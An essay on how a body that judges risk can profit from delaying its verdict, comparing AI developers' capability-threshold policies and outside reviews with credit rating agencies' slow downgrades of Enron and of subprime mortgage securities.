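# When the body judging AI safety profits from delaying its verdict

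## Why a later verdict can pay the body that gives it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies naming the abilities they would treat as dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, and describing what they will do once a model has one. Usually the company that built the model decides when it has reached that point. The company pays for the precautions that follow, and it can go on using or selling the model until it makes that decision. Credit rating agencies, stock exchanges and sports federations have been in a similar position for decades, judging the firms and athletes their own income depends on.

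OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it, because with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, is dated 3 September. Two weeks is short, and OpenAI was already tightening its monitoring in August. But an outsider cannot tell from these dates when the evidence became good enough, and OpenAI itself chose when to announce that Astra met the threshold.

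A threshold is a limit set in advance that obliges someone to act when it is crossed. A verdict is the formal decision on whether a model, a borrower or an athlete has crossed it. Lag is the time between when the evidence became sufficient and when the verdict was given.

In AI, most thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish to state their thresholds and planned responses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. Schuett, Choi and colleagues, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), include adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, and warn that not everyone does. California's Senate Bill 53 now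 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are separate organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims.

### Three dates and one deadline

Every threshold case has three dates: the day the evidence became sufficient, the day of the verdict, and the day somebody acted on it. Rules tend to set a deadline for acting on the verdict, because the verdict is a dated document and the deadline can be counted from that date.

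Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, sets a deadline that starts at the verdict. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research, or from acting against its developers' intentions, well beyond those of any model it has already analysed in public. Suppose the evidence is sufficient on 1 March, the company makes its determination on 1 June and it publishes the analysis on 1 July. The company has met its deadline, but 122 days have passed since the evidence was sufficient. Cutting the deadline to 15 days would reduce the total to 107. No deadline that starts at the verdict can shorten the 92 days before it, and a strict one may lengthen them, since a company that could not comply in time has a reason to delay the verdict until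 it can.

The same policy also requires Anthropic to publish a general risk report every three to six months and to discuss in it whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, though it may answer "not yet". The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review of a heavily redacted report becomes compulsory "if we conclude" that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic must keep briefed on its risk reports, can also demand an outside review of any report, public or private. Unless the Trust does so, Anthropic need not bring in outsiders who might dispute its verdict until it has concluded that a model crossed the threshold. To its credit, Anthropic has brought in outside reviewers before reaching any such verdict,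 but the policy did not automatically require this.

### What the decider gains by waiting

The most obvious gain from a later verdict is that income continues in the meantime. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or roughly $185 million a day. A verdict about one model would rarely threaten more than part of that revenue, but even a twentieth of it is over $9 million a day.

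Waiting also postpones the cost of acting. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced around the time of the Astra findings adds about 20% in computing overhead. Any firm would rather pay that cost later, and if a newer model replaces the old one first, the firm never pays it for the old one.

A body that judges other people's products can gain from a later verdict by keeping a client or member for longer. A rating agency that downgrades a borrower may lose the borrower's fees, and an exchange that expels a company stops collecting fees from it. Outside evaluators of AI have a similar incentive even when the company pays them nothing, because they need it to give them access again. Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its policy, which rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend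 entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Yet when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company held a general veto over publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR said it aimed to limit the company's say in future to redactions.

A company that declares a threshold crossed, and slows down as a result, may also fall behind rivals that have declared nothing. In its policy, Anthropic presents this as a problem for the public too, because if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. This may well be true, but it is also the argument that a company with a lot to lose from pausing would find most persuasive. If every company accepts it, each will wait for the others to pause first.

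Bodies sometimes delay a verdict deliberately, but small choices that each look reasonable can also delay it. The most common is to ask for more evidence only when the findings are bad.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a mild and well-documented instance. By early 2026 Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher. Five people first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the people who had first answered "unlikely". It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or rated the model lower on reflection.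 One of them turned out never to have directly answered the question.

Some of the five had probably misread the question. But people on the other side could have misread it too, and checking only one side removes errors in only one direction. METR classed the follow-ups as a minor issue and saw no reason to think that they had put strong pressure on staff, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk from the model was very low, relying on evidence from outside the report. But the procedure would have been biased in the same direction if the model had been dangerous.

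Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below them. The survey collected informed opinion about what could happen and did not measure how often it happens.

### A worked example with invented numbers

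The following figures are invented and describe no real company. Acting on a crossed threshold costs the decider $10 million a day. A crossed threshold on which nobody acts causes $100 million of harm a day. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold, and let s be the share of the harm that lands on the decider itself, through lawsuits, say, or lost customers. One more day of waiting then costs the decider 100 × s × p million dollars on average, against 10 million for acting. A decider that looks only at its own costs acts when

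p > 10 / (100s).

Suppose that new evidence raises p by two percentage points a week.

| Share of harm the decider bears (s) | Probability at which it acts | Delay compared with a decider that bears all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 10% | none |
| 0.5 | above 20% | 5 weeks |
| 0.2 | above 50% | 20 weeks |
| 0.1 or less | never | no limit |

Nobody in this example lies or misreads a test. All the deciders hold the same p at every date, and they differ only in how high p must be before they benefit from acting. As the last row shows, a decider that bears a tenth of the harm or less will not act even when it is certain.

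Over the 20 weeks in the third row, p climbs from 10% to 50% and averages 30%, so expected harm averages $30 million a day. The decider bears $6 million of that and saves $10 million by not acting, a net gain of $4 million a day. After 140 days it is $560 million better off, while everyone else has borne $3.36 billion in expected harm.

The example treats the evidence as sufficient at 10%, the point where someone who bore all the harm and all the cost would act. Real frameworks seldom include such a figure. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a risk threshold has been passed. This is an honest admission about an immature science, but it means that people can dispute the first of the three dates in almost every case.

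### Telling bias from caution

The arithmetic above leaves out a good case for waiting, because it assumes that the decider can stop acting, at no further cost, on the day an alarm proves false, and often it can't. With the same invented figures, if p is 15%, the decider bears all the harm, and acting commits it for a full year, then acting today costs $3.65 billion. If a four-week study would settle the question, waiting for it means $420 million of expected harm during the study, plus about $510 million for the 15% chance of having to act for the rest of the year. The total is about $930 million, around a quarter of the cost of acting today, so even a decider with no conflict of interest would wait.

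If the decider can reverse the action, taking precautions for the four weeks of the study and dropping them if the result is reassuring costs about $790 million, which is less than waiting costs. A restriction that applies while the verdict is still open is called an interim measure, and it greatly weakens the argument that one must choose between a hasty verdict and a late one.

Good studies of AI models take time. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that automated tests are quick to run but often reveal too little about what a model can do. Stronger evidence comes from experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or from trials that compare how people perform a task with and without the model, and both are slow. Even then, the results may be unclear. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic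 in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. That was almost four months after the date by which METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. Such a delay could reflect self-interest or honest difficulty, so it does not prove bias on its own.

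Better evidence would come from internal records. If drafts, messages or minutes showed that the assessors thought the line was crossed in March, and that the verdict waited until June because of a product launch, they would nearly settle the question. But outsiders have limited access to such material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Staff see more. The company promises in its policy to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to keep a channel for anonymous complaints, so if there were a record of bias, some employees would see it and could report it.

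Where records stay closed, patterns across many verdicts can help show whether caution explains a delay. A cautious decider should be slow to clear as well as to condemn, unless false alarms do more harm than missed dangers. Caution is a poor explanation if good news comes out in days and bad news takes months, or if delays grow with the client's fees among cases of similar difficulty. There have been too few verdicts on AI so far to look for these patterns.

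The most convincing test of whether pay delays verdicts compares the decider with another that judges the same cases on the same evidence but is paid differently. The comparison has to include false alarms as well as speed, since the second decider might be quicker only because it raises the alarm at everything. If the second decider reaches unfavorable verdicts earlier and is wrong no more often, the extra time did not make the first more accurate, and the first decider's pay becomes the most likely explanation for the delay. Credit rating comes close to this test, because borrowers pay some agencies and investors pay others, and both kinds have rated the same companies.

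## Credit ratings: Enron and the timing of downgrades

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Three American agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down to D, with plus and minus signs for the steps, or notches, in between. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade, meaning a reasonably safe loan. Bond traders call lower grades junk. Moody's uses a different set of letters, and its equivalent of BBB- is Baa3.

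Credit ratings help predict which bonds will default. Fewer than 1% of AAA bonds default over ten years or more, while about 20% of BB bonds and 55% of CCC bonds default over fifteen years, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff report on why nobody raised the alarm about the energy company Enron.

Risk rises gradually down the rating scale, but the consequences of a downgrade increase sharply at the bottom of investment grade, so a downgrade below that threshold amounts to a verdict on the borrower. A fall from BBB to BBB- may cost a borrower some extra interest, while a fall one notch further, to BB+, can force its lenders to sell its debt. By 2002 at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and over a hundred state laws and regulations referred to the ratings of officially recognised agencies. Many of them limited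 or penalised what banks, insurers and pension funds held below investment grade, and private contracts often used the same threshold.

One analyst follows each company and recommends a rating to a committee of four to twelve people, who vote in private. The company usually hears of a change beforehand and can appeal, which takes a day or two. A committee may revisit a rating only once every year or eighteen months. In between, an analyst can put the company on a watch list without calling the committee, but this only warns of a possible downgrade.

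Until the late 1960s the agencies sold their ratings to investors. Photocopiers then let one subscriber copy the ratings for everyone else, so around 1970 the agencies began charging borrowers instead. This arrangement is called issuer-pays because a borrower that sells bonds is known as an issuer. In 2002 the typical fee for a simple deal was 0.02% or 0.03% of the amount borrowed, or $200,000 to $300,000 on a $1 billion bond. Moody's took in $797 million in 2001, about 85% of it from ratings. A few small agencies, including Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings, still charged investors.

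### Enron, October to December 2001

In the spring of 2000 all three large agencies rated Enron three notches above junk. Enron needed an investment-grade rating to run its trading business, and it lobbied for a higher one. The agencies asked how much the trading business earned on its own, a figure that Moody's chief credit officer called "fundamental" to judging the company. Enron said it did not have that kind of detail, and the agencies accepted this. In May 2001 an independent research firm, Off Wall Street, called Enron a bad bet because its trading profits were weakening.

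In early October 2001 Enron told Moody's and S&P that it would soon write off $1 billion and reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It announced its results on 16 October. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that partnerships run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had hidden losses and debts. On 22 October Enron revealed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, was investigating, and on 24 October Fastow resigned. On 25 October S&P changed its outlook on Enron to negative and Fitch put the company on watch, but neither lowered its rating, and the downgrades began on 29 October.

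| Date in 2001 | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29 October | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 29 October | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 1 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ |
| 5 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- |
| 9 November | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- |
| 28 November | B2 | B- | CC |

On 2 November Ronald Barone, the S&P director overseeing the Enron rating, told investors he had great confidence there were "no more surprises to come". Six days later Enron restated four and a half years of accounts. On 19 November it disclosed a $690 million obligation that none of the agencies had known about, and S&P reaffirmed Enron's investment-grade rating the next day.

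By then Enron had agreed to merge with Dynegy, another energy company. All three agencies told the Senate staff that the merger was the only reason they kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November. That day, with the deal falling apart, Moody's cut Enron by five notches, S&P by six and Fitch by more than eight. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

The length of the lag depends on when the evidence became sufficient. It was 42 days from the *Journal*'s story and 20 days from 8 November. The later date is easier to defend, because Enron had just admitted that years of its accounts were wrong. Around then, Moody's also told the company it was seriously considering a cut to junk. Enron's bonds were already trading at junk levels, and Nye asks in *The Ratings Fallout From Enron* why the company still had an investment-grade rating.

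In early November, Moody's worried that the merger terms made it too easy for Dynegy and the two banks financing the deal to walk away. After Moody's warned Enron about a downgrade, an executive at Citigroup, one of those banks, telephoned Moody's chief executive, who said he did not get involved in ratings. Another Citigroup official and the head of J.P. Morgan Chase, the second bank, then met a senior Moody's executive and agreed to change the terms. Moody's cut Enron to one notch above junk, but no lower. The bankers negotiating over the rating had money at stake in it, though one could also say that Moody's used its power to get Enron's lenders a firmer deal.

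The Senate staff doubted that fees explained the delay. Borrowers need ratings and have very few agencies to choose from, so an agency has little reason to fear losing a client. The staff blamed poor diligence. For example, S&P's analysts had not read Enron's proxy statement, a routine filing to shareholders that named Fastow as the general partner of one of the partnerships. Barone told the senators that "this was not a ratings problem. This was a fraud problem."

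The staff's point about captive clients is good, but it covers only the fear of losing a client outright. An agency that charges for each bond it rates also loses income when its downgrade shuts a borrower out of the bond market. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone at the three agencies considered this loss when rating Enron, and the merger and the unread filings explain most of what they did.

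### When the downgrade itself does the damage

Enron had signed contracts with rating triggers, clauses that made debts fall due early if it was downgraded. S&P's cut to BBB- on 9 November set off the trigger on the surprise $690 million debt, allowing the creditor to demand repayment by 27 November. Under two other triggers, Enron would have to repay $2.4 billion to one trust and $915 million to another if any one of the three agencies cut it to junk while its share price was below a set level.

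An agency in this position may believe that a borrower deserves a BB+ rating but know that announcing it could bankrupt the company within weeks. The agency would have this reason to hesitate no matter who paid it. Mark Soliman, an accounting professor whom LaPlante (2005) interviewed for Stanford's business school, said Moody's had given many companies a chance to "ride it out" and could often argue that an earlier downgrade would have forced a premature bankruptcy.

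But this argument is strongest for the weakest borrowers. The more debt a company has tied to its rating, the more harm a downgrade does, and the longer an agency that reasons this way will delay. Meanwhile, people keep lending to the company or holding its bonds, relying on a rating the agency no longer fully believes. The triggers probably did not decide when the agencies downgraded Enron. The agencies knew about the two large ones, but none had asked whether there were others, as an agency seriously worried about triggers would surely have done.

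The triggers make it harder to compare agencies. Enron's two largest triggers depended on ratings from the three big agencies, so a small agency paid by investors could have rated Enron junk without making those debts fall due.

### Who downgraded first

Most of the research compares one or more of the big three with Egan-Jones. *An examination of rating agencies' actions around the investment-grade boundary* (Johnson 2003), a Federal Reserve working paper whose final version appeared in 2004, compares S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones. When S&P moved a company off BBB-, it tended to move it toward the grade Egan-Jones had already given. According to passages reproduced in *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a page on Egan-Jones' website, S&P's new grade was correlated with the grade Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks before.

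Johnson also found that one-day downgrades from BBB- tended to cover more notches than those from neighbouring grades. Perhaps the big agencies kept some borrowers at BBB- when they were already in serious danger of default, or perhaps falling to junk harms some companies so badly that a deeper cut has to follow. The passages on the Egan-Jones site favour the first explanation, since S&P's large downgrades came after a steady accumulation of bad news that Egan-Jones's ratings already reflected.

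In a study published in 2006, Soliman, William Beaver and Catherine Shakespeare compared Egan-Jones ratings from 1997 to 2002 with Moody's. They checked how closely each agency's ratings followed stock and bond prices and which agency changed its ratings first. Egan-Jones followed prices more closely and, on good news, led by a significant margin. On bad news, by LaPlante's account, Moody's did better, and it was also better at predicting default. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that Egan-Jones led on downgrades too. Egan-Jones uses the study to advertise leads of up to 237 days, but that figure is a maximum chosen by the company selling the ratings.

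In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by investors. Moody's changed its ratings less and was slower to identify borrowers at risk of default. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers better by risk, so it is hard to argue that it was early only because it warned about every borrower. They also estimated the losses investors could have avoided by following Rapid Ratings' signals.

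The fullest study of timing, *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013), covers all three big agencies from July 1997 to December 2007. It tests whether one agency's past rating changes help to predict another's next ones. Egan-Jones counts as leading S&P if its downgrades predict S&P's but not the reverse. The study also estimates how much a downgrade by one agency raises the probability that another will follow.

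Up to June 2002, downgrades by Egan-Jones predicted downgrades by the big three, but not the reverse. When later years were included, the prediction worked in both directions. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the big three more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by one of the big three made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four. These are the periods over which the effect was detectable, not average delays. Egan-Jones's lead could also come partly from chance differences in when each agency's committee met, although chance would not favour the same agency for years.

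*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2019), the published version, adds data from after 2007 and reports that some of the differences have been fading. It attributes the big agencies' greater speed to the tighter regulation of 2002 to 2006. If that is right, public scrutiny shortened the lag even though borrowers still paid for the ratings.

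*The Making of Fallen Angels*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that ratings of risky BBB companies, which sit just above junk, were still slow to adjust after 2009. Together with heavy demand for investment-grade bonds, this let the riskier companies borrow more cheaply than safer ones with the same grade. When the pandemic hit in 2020, an unprecedented number of companies fell to junk.

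### Stability and reversals

The main defence of the big agencies is that their ratings are meant to change slowly. Many pension funds and insurers must sell a bond once it falls below investment grade, and selling is expensive. If a fund sells a $10 million holding after a downgrade, buys it back when the agency reverses the downgrade, and loses 2% on each trade, the false alarm costs it about $400,000. Such a fund wants ratings that ignore temporary trouble, and the agencies mostly supply them. S&P found that a company rated A or above had almost an 88% chance of still having that rating a year later. Beaver and Soliman thought that Moody's and Egan-Jones were selling different products to different customers, and called the criticism of the big agencies over Enron "misfocused".

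Cornaggia and Cornaggia tested this defence and found that Moody's still lagged after they allowed for its aversion to changing ratings. A policy of stability may explain some of the delay, but in that comparison it did not explain all of it.

The defence also fits Enron badly. A fund that bought Enron bonds because their rating was steady saw four weeks of small cuts and then a drop of five notches or more in a single day, when it was too late to sell at a decent price.

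But speed has drawbacks too. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with each of the big three in turn and found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were more accurate overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate, sometimes less. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer multi-notch cuts, but it was also more likely to reverse itself. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements*, counted 2,013 stand-alone downgrades by Egan-Jones across 1,502 companies between 1999 and 2017, against 1,187 by S&P across 1,432.

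The slower agency was not always more accurate. S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones, so some of its extra time may have improved its ratings. But Fitch was no more accurate than Egan-Jones, and Moody's was worse than Rapid Ratings at ranking borrowers by risk. S&P and Fitch are paid in the same way, so payment cannot explain why S&P outperformed Egan-Jones and Fitch did not.

Investors' reactions do not settle which ratings contain more new information. Nguyen and colleagues found that large investors sold shares around Egan-Jones downgrades but did not respond to downgrades by the big three, which suggests that the big three's downgrades contained little new information by then. Qin and Zhou found that the market responded more strongly after rating changes by the issuer-paid agencies. But a strong response may not reflect new information, because a fund that must sell a bond once it is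 rated BB+ will sell even if it expected the downgrade.

### Fees or something else

The agencies in these studies differ in more than who pays them. Until December 2007 the government did not officially recognise Egan-Jones, so regulations did not force anyone to act on its ratings, and it was freer to change them quickly. *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) tested whether Egan-Jones slowed down after it was recognised. It did not, and its ratings remained timelier than those of Moody's, which the authors took as evidence that payment matters more than recognition. However, recognition did not change existing contracts, so Egan-Jones may still have had less power than Moody's to bankrupt a company by downgrading it.

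Chin (2015), in *Accounting Quality and Credit Ratings' Ability to Predict Default*, points out that S&P receives private information from the companies it rates, while Egan-Jones uses only public information. This makes S&P's slowness harder to excuse, because it should have been the first to know.

If fees cause the delay, it should be longer when an agency has more to gain from pleasing the borrower. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, whose 2012 paper Egan-Jones quotes, found a similar pattern in rating levels. S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did if the company had a lot of short-term debt, had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had used S&P to rate few of its bonds. S&P could hope to win future business from these companies.

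Chin tried several measures of this kind and got mixed results. In a number of cases, a measure meant to capture S&P's conflict of interest was related to Egan-Jones's ratings in much the same way as to S&P's, although borrowers did not pay Egan-Jones. Such a measure probably reflects something about the companies themselves. Chin also found that both agencies were slower to downgrade companies that had managed their earnings upward, which fees cannot explain. Enron was an extreme example of such a company.

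Egan-Jones both upgraded and downgraded companies earlier than the big agencies did. In the longer sample of Berwart and colleagues, its lead was clearer on upgrades, because the big agencies had partly caught up on downgrades. Being slow in both directions looks more like general caution than favouritism. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that fees delayed downgrades, although an agency could be cautious in general and a little more so when a good client is in trouble.

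Concern for reputation counters the influence of fees, because ratings that investors distrust are worth little to the borrowers who buy them. *Testing conflicts of interest at bond rating agencies with market anticipation* examined how much the market had anticipated rating changes and, according to its subtitle, found "evidence that reputation incentives dominate". But reputation is a weaker restraint on any single verdict, because an agency can rate thousands of ordinary companies correctly without looking hard enough to catch an Enron.

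On balance, the timing studies make it likely that who pays a rating agency has some effect on how quickly it downgrades. They do not show that this is the main cause of delays, and nearly all of them rely on one small investor-paid agency.

### What a differently paid rival did to S&P

Han Xia's 2014 study, summarised in the CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), examined whether S&P's own ratings changed once Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. The sample was 588 companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones began covering them between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's probability of default with a standard model and checked how closely S&P's rating followed it before and after Egan-Jones's coverage began.

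Afterwards S&P's ratings were about three times as responsive to changes in risk. Share prices also fell further in the three days around an S&P downgrade, which suggests that the downgrades gave investors more new information.

Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked them just as investors were growing worried, when S&P would have been paying closer attention anyway. Xia therefore looked for more direct evidence of causation, and found that S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. General worry about a company would not obviously produce that pattern, but fear of embarrassment would, because an agency looks far worse for missing a default that a small competitor had warned about than for being late with an upgrade.

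Fitch's growth into a third large agency had the opposite effect. Earlier research cited in the summary found that S&P's and Moody's ratings became less informative and friendlier to borrowers because Fitch competed for the same borrowers' fees. A borrower unhappy with S&P could take its business to Fitch, but it had no business to offer Egan-Jones, whose customers were lenders.

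## Credit ratings: mortgage securities in 2007 and the reforms that followed

Few of the agencies' internal messages about Enron became public, so outsiders can only infer why the downgrades came late. More is known about the mortgage securities that S&P rated before the 2008 financial crisis, because investigators obtained its emails, spreadsheets and minutes. With these records, outsiders can compare what S&P's staff believed with what S&P published.

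### How home loans became triple-A bonds

A bank would buy thousands of home loans and sell bonds, called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank divided each deal into layers called tranches. When borrowers defaulted, the bottom tranche absorbed the losses until it was used up, and then the next one up began to lose money. The amount a pool could lose before a tranche lost money was that tranche's cushion, or credit enhancement. A rating agency estimated the pool's likely losses and gave AAA to tranches whose cushion was far larger than the estimate.

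In a hypothetical $1 billion mortgage pool, a 4% cushion would protect investors in the lowest rated tranche from the first $40 million of losses, and a 20% cushion would protect investors in the AAA tranche from the first $200 million.

Banks also pooled lower tranches from many deals and divided the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Most of a CDO could earn an AAA rating as long as the tranches inside it were unlikely to fail together, which was a poor assumption if house prices fell nationwide. A CDO's rating also depended heavily on the ratings of the RMBS inside it, so it was wrong from the start if those ratings were about to fall.

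*DOJ Lawsuit Against S&P and McGraw Hill* (Stein, 2013) reports that the US Justice Department put S&P's fee for each new deal at $150,000 to $750,000. Between September 2004 and October 2007, S&P rated more than $2.8 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and nearly $1.2 trillion of collateralized debt obligations.

Rating agencies had much more reason to fear losing a client over mortgage deals than the Senate staff argued they had in the Enron case. The same investment banks arranged one deal after another, and a bank that disliked an agency's model could take its next deal to a competitor. Monitoring existing ratings won the agencies no new business, and after a ten-month examination of the three big agencies, the SEC (2008) found that this monitoring appeared less robust than their work on new ratings.

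### What S&P's staff knew, and when

The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 and settled two years later. As a condition of the settlement, S&P acknowledged the facts in this part of the story, which appear in the department's *Statement of Facts*.

S&P had rules against this conflict. Its 2004 code barred analysts from considering the fee when they rated an issuer, and a 2005 policy barred employees from mentioning a commercial relationship to influence an analyst. Yet in 2004 the head of S&P's CDO group set commercial goals for an update of the model that rated CDOs. The goals were for the new version to have little effect on one profitable line of deals and to raise ratings by two or three notches on another, where S&P wanted a larger market share. When a senior analyst proposed changes that would have lost S&P business, the head of the group resisted them.

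S&P planned to release the new model some time after 11 July 2005. That month an investment bank complained that S&P would lose its advantage over Moody's and Fitch on certain lower-rated pools. The managing director in charge of the group then reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

The warnings about the loans themselves began on 14 November 2006, when the head of the group that monitored RMBS ratings sent two executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals (those backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit) that S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion under the lowest-rated tranche. In the invented pool above, which had a $40 million cushion, that would mean at least $10 million of overdue loans. According to minutes of a January 2007 meeting, the group discussed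 a deflating housing bubble and thought that bonds rated A and below were in trouble in 80% of the deals.

On 7 February the monitoring staff recommended putting the lower tranches of about 30 deals on CreditWatch Negative, S&P's public watch list, and those of about 20 more on an internal list. Under one stress test, some of these tranches would default within seven months. According to the meeting's agenda, rating actions would follow only after staff had discussed and understood the "impact of rating actions to the SF business". SF stood for structured finance, the department that rated these deals.

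Five days later a committee that included members of the group rating new deals put 18 tranches from only 11 deals on watch. The head of monitoring wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives, fearing for the ratings business, were stopping her from downgrading as she wanted. One managing director said he was told at the time that the executive in charge of structured finance, who was not on the firm's analytical side, had decided to allow only "incremental downgrades".

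By 11 June analysts had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. On average, seriously overdue loans now exceeded the cushion protecting the tranches rated BBB or lower. Some of that money could still be recovered, since some borrowers catch up and repossessed houses can be sold. But on 27 June managers circulated a senior analyst's estimate that losses on the 2006 deals could exceed 25% of the original loans. A 25% loss in the invented pool would be $250 million, enough to reach the AAA investors.

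Two days later S&P decided to speed up its review. On 10 July it put 612 classes of subprime RMBS on watch, and on 12 July it announced large-scale downgrades. From 7 February until the July announcement, S&P had continued to issue and confirm ratings for CDOs built largely from subprime RMBS, without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its staff expected.

In February, the monitoring staff recommended putting about 50 deals on watch. For those the committee left off, the lag was about five months. It was probably shorter for the hundreds of other deals that S&P acted on in July, because the evidence against them may not have been sufficient until June.

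The CDO ratings are harder to excuse. S&P could have demanded larger cushions from new CDOs, or stopped rating them for a few weeks, without knowing exactly which RMBS would fall. Either would have been a reasonable interim measure and would have cost S&P fees.

### What the government alleged and what S&P admitted

The Justice Department's complaint of 2013 went well beyond what S&P acknowledged in 2015.

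| Subject | Alleged in 2013 | Acknowledged in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating models | S&P weakened and delayed updates to protect its market share and profits | Commercial goals shaped the update of one model, and S&P slowed its release after a bank complained |
| Downgrades | Business executives rejected analysts' recommendations in order to go on serving the banks | S&P did not follow the February recommendations, and colleagues recalled complaints about business pressure |
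| CDO ratings | S&P issued ratings from March to October 2007 that it knew were inflated | S&P made no adjustment for expected downgrades between 7 February and 10 July |
| Fraud | S&P schemed to defraud investors | No admission |

In *Acting Associate Attorney General Tony West Speaks at the Press Conference*, West alleged that S&P executives received an internal email on 11 July, the day before the mass downgrades, saying that CDO deals then closing would be downgraded "if we don't stop them". That same day, S&P allegedly gave triple-A ratings to two new CDOs backed by subprime bonds. The Department of Justice said that nearly every CDO S&P rated from March to October 2007 failed, and that federally insured institutions lost more than $5 billion on them.

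Other emails in the complaint describe delays. Insurance Journal (2013) quotes an S&P analyst who wrote in March 2005 that a new version of the RMBS model "could have been released months ago" if staff had not had to adjust the subprime numbers "to preserve market share". In July 2007 another analyst told a client that people inside S&P had pushed hard to downgrade earlier, but that the leadership was afraid of upsetting clients and of moving before Fitch and Moody's. This analyst was new and was describing what senior people thought, so the email is weak evidence of their motives, but it suggests how three competing agencies could each wait for the others to downgrade first.

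Standard & Poor's (2013) answered that it had seen the same subprime data as everyone else, including government officials who said in 2007 that the problems appeared contained. Another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO the government cited. S&P had downgraded a record 400 RMBS ratings in 2006, and in February 2007 it was the first agency to act against new deals whose loan pools had not yet had losses. It counted 637 downgrades and warnings between February and July 2007 on subprime RMBS issued in 2006, and said these had forced banks to put more protection behind AAA-rated CDOs.

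Some of this is persuasive. S&P was evidently not slower than its main competitors, and the loans deteriorated faster than most people expected. The count of 637 is weaker evidence, because it runs into July and may include some of the mass actions. The agencies may all have given the same ratings by honest mistake, but banks paid the other agencies too. Whatever officials believed, S&P's own monitoring staff had asked for more warnings than the company issued.

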